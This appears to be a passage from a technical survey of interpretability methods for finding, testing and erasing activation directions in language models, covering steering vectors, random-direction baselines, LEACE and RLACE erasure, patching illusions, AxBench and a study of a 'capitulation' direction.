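If v maximises ‖Jv‖, so does −v, so power iteration does not determine which sign to use. MELBO and the exponential version of deep causal transcoding do distinguish v from −v, because they take larger steps or use higher derivatives. Ayyub tested only one sign of each vector when mapping the layers and may therefore have missed some behaviours. The two signs need not have opposite meanings. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes a different search, which trains small sets of extra weights to make a model's answers unusual and then takes the mean difference in activations. Of 20 such vectors, five closely reproduced the effect of the extra weights, and three of those corresponded to clear concepts such as empathy. One of the other two added a third character to the conversation, while its reverse produced poetic, alliterative text, so the vector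 may have combined two unrelated behaviours.

A large effect may also have no interesting meaning. Ayyub used the KL divergence of the output to decide which vectors to examine, but high values sometimes came from a change in formatting, or from one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer. Ranking by singular value was no better. In the arithmetic experiment, the vectors that helped were not the top-ranked ones from their source layers. Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values were nearly equal, which makes the individual vectors noisy, but some of them were still useful. Part of the problem was the steering strength. Ayyub added the vectors to outputs whose size varied about 50-fold across layers, so a fixed strength was too high for early layers and too low for late ones. Setting the strength to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream gave more coherent results.

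The results also depend on the prompt, since J is different in every context. Power steering worked best on prompts where the model had two competing responses or an ability it was not using. On prompts for code and stories, it mostly changed the style or format. Averaging Jacobians made the J-lens less dependent on context, but it did not clearly help power steering. Vectors from the summed Jacobians of 32 prompts, taken from both the corrigibility and survival questions, transferred between the two sets no better than vectors from one prompt.

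Finally, the search can find directions along which the model's activations rarely vary. Steering along them shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from anything it does without steering. One MELBO vector made a chat model treat questions about taming animals as questions about the game Minecraft. The steered model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, although the unsteered model could give the right ones.

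To check for this, Ayyub measured how much of each arithmetic vector was present in unsteered activations, relative to random unit vectors. For the vector from layers 7 to 25, the ratio was 3.7 on arithmetic problems like the original and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics. For the vector from layers 9 to 18, the ratio was 2.2 on the arithmetic problems and 5.4 on the word problems, so it may represent answering questions in general. The contrast between kinds of prompt is informative, but a ratio above one is weak evidence by itself, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and any vector along a high-variance direction would tend to have a ratio above one.

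### Choosing a fair random direction

The choice of random direction has changed the conclusions of *sensitive-direction* experiments, which push activations along different directions and measure how large a push is needed to change the output. If models suppress small amounts of noise but respond to their own features, a push along a real feature should change the output at a smaller size than a random push. Early results seemed to confirm this. In GPT-2 small, moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output after a shorter distance than moving it towards a random point, even when the random points had the same mean and covariance as real activations.

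Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in these experiments. Moving an activation x towards a target y shifts it along y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Using the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction avoids this.

| Direction | Matches the covariance of real activations | Subtracts the original activation |
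|---|---|---|
| Random, equally likely to point anywhere | No | No |
| Towards a random activation | Yes | Yes |
| Towards a real activation | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between two random activations | Yes | No |
| Difference between two real activations | Yes | No |

Lee and Heimersheim tested all five types of direction on about two million tokens, perturbing activations in the middle of the model. Directions computed by subtracting the original activation had larger effects than those computed without it. Without the subtraction, real and random activations had almost the same effect, so most of the apparent sensitivity to real features had come from the subtraction. Both had a larger effect than fully random directions, which shows that matching the covariance also matters.

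The new baselines also changed a finding about sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation imperfectly from a few learned directions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction had changed GPT-2's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving it the same distance in a fully random direction, so the reconstruction errors looked abnormally harmful. Compared with the covariance-matched baselines, the errors' effect was roughly normal in the middle of the model, although the gap still varied between layers.

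The learned directions all had more effect than fully random ones. Compared with the matched baseline, some had more effect and some had less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many directions it used at once. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output did not find more influential directions than ordinary autoencoders did. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the directions from these output-preserving autoencoders are spread more evenly across activation space, which would make them more like fully random directions.

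Later experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models used differences between real activations as the random baseline. Mean differences for language, programming language and gender changed later layers at much smaller angles than this baseline did. Sparse-autoencoder directions behaved much like the baseline. This is better evidence that models respond especially strongly to some concept directions, but it may not remove the original flaw entirely. Pushing an English prompt towards Mandarin subtracts the average English activation, which probably resembles the prompt's own activation. A fairer baseline would subtract the same English average from the average of an unrelated set of texts.

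## Testing whether the model uses a direction

All the methods so far return a direction whether or not the model uses it. Each has a property that holds by construction, but neither a theorem about very small steps nor high accuracy on held-out texts establishes how the direction affects behaviour. Galeone and colleagues' mean difference, for example, detected invented entities perfectly but did not make the model refuse.

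| Method | What holds by construction | What it assumes | Test it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The weights minimise the loss on the training labels | The labels coincide with nothing except the concept | Ablation and steering |
| Mean difference | Ablating it makes the average training activations of the two classes equal | Everything else averages out between the classes | Steering, compared with matched random directions |
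| First-order Taylor estimate | The error vanishes faster than the step as the step shrinks | The gradient hardly changes over the actual step | A real patch of the same size |
| Step corrected by the pulled-back Fisher matrix | It gives the smallest second-order change in output for a chosen shift in a score | The step is small and the score measures the concept | The effect on longer texts |
| J-lens vector | It is an average gradient over many texts | The average describes the present context | Swaps, and a false-alarm rate for readouts |
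| Top singular vector | It has the largest first-order effect on a later layer for its length | A large effect means something | Ablation without steering |
| Direction optimised for patching | It does well on the training patches | The patch works through a pathway the model normally uses | New prompts, and a check of the pathway |
| LEACE, an erasure method | No linear classifier beats a constant guess on the erased training data | Later layers cannot use what is left | The change in behaviour |

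Control tasks and the Taylor reliability score make some of these methods safer to use, but they do not replace the tests in the last column.

### Necessity, sufficiency and fair comparisons

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether pushing the activation along it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 when a concept is present and both 0 when it is absent. If the output is the larger of the two, ablating the first coordinate by setting it to 0 changes nothing when the concept is present, because the second is still 1, but raising the first to 1 when the concept is absent changes the output from 0 to 1. If the output is the smaller of the two, ablating the first coordinate changes the output from 1 to 0, but raising it alone has no effect. A null result from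 one test is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a direction.

Almost any large enough change to an activation will alter the output, so researchers should compare a candidate direction's effect with the effects of random directions. The random directions should match the candidate in length and covariance, and in how much of the original activation they subtract. With 19 random directions, a candidate that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. A researcher who picked the candidate as the best of 12 should compare it with the best of 12 random directions.

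Researchers should also compare two directions at equal levels of side effects, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The test prompts should differ from those used to find the direction and from those used to choose the layer, strength and sign.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Much of the early work on ablation came from fairness research, where the aim was to stop a classifier from using an attribute such as gender. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP:

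1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because other directions still carry part of the information. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means start at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which are 3 apart. Removing the component along the discriminant, (1, 2), moves them to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), which are still 2.7 apart. If the classes are Gaussian, a new classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.97. Removing the component along the mean difference, (1, 0), moves both means to the origin in one step.

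*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that projecting the mean difference out of word vectors once blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection also shortens the vectors, so enough of them would reduce every vector to zero.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned erasure into a test of what a model uses. The method removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measures how much its word predictions change. Properties that probes could read accurately did not always matter for the predictions. But if an erasure method removes many directions, some of the change in behaviour may come from the loss of other information.

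Erasing a direction can also remove too little, as an experiment on GPT-2 XL showed. The experimenter trained a linear classifier on activations from the middle of the model to tell sentences about men from sentences about women. Removing the classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a newly trained classifier only from 95% to 90% and barely changed the text the model generated.

The experimenter then tried RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as an adversarial game. One side trains a linear predictor to recover the concept, while the other adjusts a projection to prevent this. Removing the RLACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. The RLACE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the classifier's direction. The classifier had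 found the direction with the cleanest separation, while RLACE had found one with a larger gap between the classes, similar to the difference between a filter and a pattern. The small effect of the first ablation therefore did not show that GPT-2 made no use of gender.

Fabien, at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, followed this up in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) by patching one direction between sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" and measuring how far the prediction moved towards that of the other sentence. Probe directions did badly, and so did the gradient direction for "she" over "he", although it had worked almost as well as RLACE in GPT-2. Of these methods, only RLACE also worked on harder sentences and, to some extent, in French, although it was trained on English data.

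A direction that works on one set of new prompts may not work on another. Fabien also used gradient descent to find the direction that made patching work best. This direction slightly outperformed RLACE on the original tests, including the French ones. But it did much worse on web text in which Fabien had automatically swapped names and pronouns, while ablating a mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

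### LEACE and the mean difference

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the mean difference works so well for erasure. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the means are all equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

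Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ

where μ is the average of all activations and Σ_h is their covariance. Since w points along the Fisher discriminant, LEACE uses the discriminant to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along Δμ, whereas ordinary ablation uses one array for both jobs.

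In the same two-dimensional example, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (−2h₂, h₂). With classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for removing h₁ altogether. LEACE changes the activations less because it keeps the part of h₁ that is noise shared with h₂. If the activations have the same variance in every direction and no correlations, the two edits are identical, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a steering direction is then a special case of LEACE.

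This guarantee does not rule out all remaining linear information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples well when the class means are equal. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positive examples score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. The class means can also be equal overall but differ within a subgroup. If the concept raises a score by 1 in medical texts and lowers it by 1 in legal texts, the effects cancel in a balanced dataset, but a classifier for medical texts alone can still use the score.

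The theorem also doesn't cover the layers after the edit. These layers are nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear classifier cannot. Attention can also bring the concept back from other positions if the edit covers only one. *Concept scrubbing*, which the LEACE paper also introduces, therefore applies the erasure at every layer in turn. Even then, the model's behaviour has to be measured separately.

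### When a patch opens a new pathway

An intervention can produce the expected behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. Patching along a unit vector v from activation h_A into activation h_B changes the output metric, to first order, by

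[v·(h_A − h_B)] × (∇m·v)

The patch works only if the two activations differ along v and the output responds to v. But different parts of v can supply these two properties:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected part differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The dormant part can affect the output but is the same for both prompts. Patching along either part alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along their sum adds half of the difference in the disconnected part to the dormant part, which can change the output.

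Their toy network has one input x, three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The network copies its input through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. Suppose we run it on 1 and patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 using the hidden units from a run on 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should after a successful patch, even though h₃ has not changed.

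Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and one in the residual stream. They also computed a direction in the residual stream from the gradient of three later heads' attention to the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

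| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
| Optimised direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
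| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer's activations did not help to switch the name, but replacing them along one direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect on later computation. The hidden layer has 3,072 coordinates and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden layer's dimensions are disconnected in this way. The two directions in the residual stream kept much more of their effect.

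A gradient at the MLP's hidden layer has no disconnected part, because backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of the output weights. The gradient can still be dormant, meaning that the output is sensitive to that direction but real activations never vary along it. A probe, by contrast, depends on how activations vary and can use a disconnected direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a sound direction may also have a disconnected part. In the toy network, h₃ is clearly the right direction, but only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of its vector (0, 0, 1) affects the output. Patching with only that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as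 an illusion.

This counterexample depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales the remaining part to length one and patches along the line it spans. The output is then 5, and h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with one output responds to only one line in its hidden space. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

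Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They add that a logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so three with an effect this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues optimised each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

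Wu and colleagues ran the names task themselves and found nearly the same success rates, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The dispute is mostly about interpretation. One could also describe the MLP as containing two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they argue that a similar direction should exist in almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Under either interpretation, patching that one direction does not show what the MLP contributes when nobody intervenes.

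### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

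| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to make example responses likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
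| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe and the mean difference were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature by its detection score greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. These results agree with Sadeghi and Becker's, but they cover far more concepts and are based on full responses instead of changes in probability.

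The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 0.914. AxBench also didn't test random steering directions, so it is unclear whether the probe's steering score of 0.098 is better than a random direction would get at a suitable strength. Even the mean difference scored about a quarter as high as a prompt on steering.

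Wu and colleagues also plotted how strongly the steered responses expressed the concept against how well they followed instructions, so the methods can be compared at the same level of instruction-following. ReFT-r1 produced the strongest expression of the concept at every level. It learns a single direction from a loss that combines detecting the concept with producing example responses under steering. The vector trained on the responses alone came last.

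In AxBench, two gradient methods had detection scores of 0.426 and 0.246, both worse than guessing. These scores are little evidence about the gradient directions discussed in earlier sections, because both methods attribute the output of a newly trained classifier to individual tokens rather than taking gradients of the language model's own output. AxBench did not test either method for steering.

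### Statistical significance and the capitulation direction

A direction can predict a behaviour better than chance and still have no detectable effect on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports an example from eight Qwen and Llama models. The researchers asked trivia questions from a pool of 568, then objected to the answers with remarks like "That doesn't sound right to me." For each model, they took the mean difference in activations between cases where it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and cases where it held firm on the same question.

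The researchers set a significance threshold by shuffling the outcomes within each question 20 times and taking the average AUROC plus two standard deviations. Seven of the eight directions exceeded this threshold. They had also decided in advance to call a direction usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70, which only the three largest models achieved. They then ablated the direction in three models and tested those models on new questions.

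| Model | AUROC | Significance threshold | Switches to a wrong answer before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions were statistically significant, but only the one in Qwen-7B had a clear effect. The researchers conclude that a direction's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts its causal relevance. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so that model's direction might matter as much as Qwen-7B's. A fourth ablation, in Qwen-14B, would have tested the pattern, but the researchers postponed it to save money.

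The experiment also did not ablate a random direction in Qwen-7B as a control. Its negative control is the weak direction in Qwen-1.5B, which cannot show how sensitive Qwen-7B is to ablation in general. The directions may also partly encode the wording of the objection. Each question was paired with each type of objection only once, so when a model switched its answer to a question after one objection and kept it after another, the two objections were always of different types. Directions computed separately for each type were positively aligned in every model, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

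Small effects like this are also sensitive to numerical precision. Running the same model at reduced precision changed 10 to 12% of the outcome labels, so the researchers used full precision throughout.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compares probes, mean differences and optimised vectors in a model small enough to search thoroughly. The team trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines up to six numbers to reach a target. It writes out each step, can backtrack from a dead end, and solves 71% of test puzzles.

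The study looked for two kinds of correctness at many positions and components: whether the model could still reach the target from its current numbers, and whether its final answer would be right. Probes for the final answer did better than chance early in the reasoning and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. In attention heads, the mean differences for the two kinds of correctness had cosine similarities of around 0.5, so they overlapped only partly. The study also optimised vectors by gradient descent through the frozen model to make a correct final answer more likely.

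None of the three methods reliably improved the model's answers. Nwadike and colleagues compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 held-out puzzles. The table shows the results for some of the attention-head experiments.

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 available heads | 3 | 7 |

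Steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering the heads where the classes were furthest apart, and reversing the mean difference did not consistently reverse its effect. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. The vectors also changed the length of the reasoning and how often the model backtracked.

With 256 puzzles, a gain of one percentage point is fewer than three answers, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The test was also harder than the training task. Nwadike and colleagues optimised the vectors to improve the final answer after reasoning that was already written, but in the test the model had to write new reasoning. The labels may also contain errors. The paper lists 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as numbers that cannot be combined to make 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. Similar mistakes in the data would weaken the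 directions for reaching the target, but not those for the final answer.

Despite these results, the model could be using its correctness signal to determine when to backtrack. Steering the model towards "correct" would then keep it on a bad path without helping it find a better one. A test would be to steer the model towards "dead end" while it is on a good path and check whether it backtracks. Nwadike and colleagues did count backtracking steps when steering towards correctness, and found increases and decreases with no common pattern across methods and positions.
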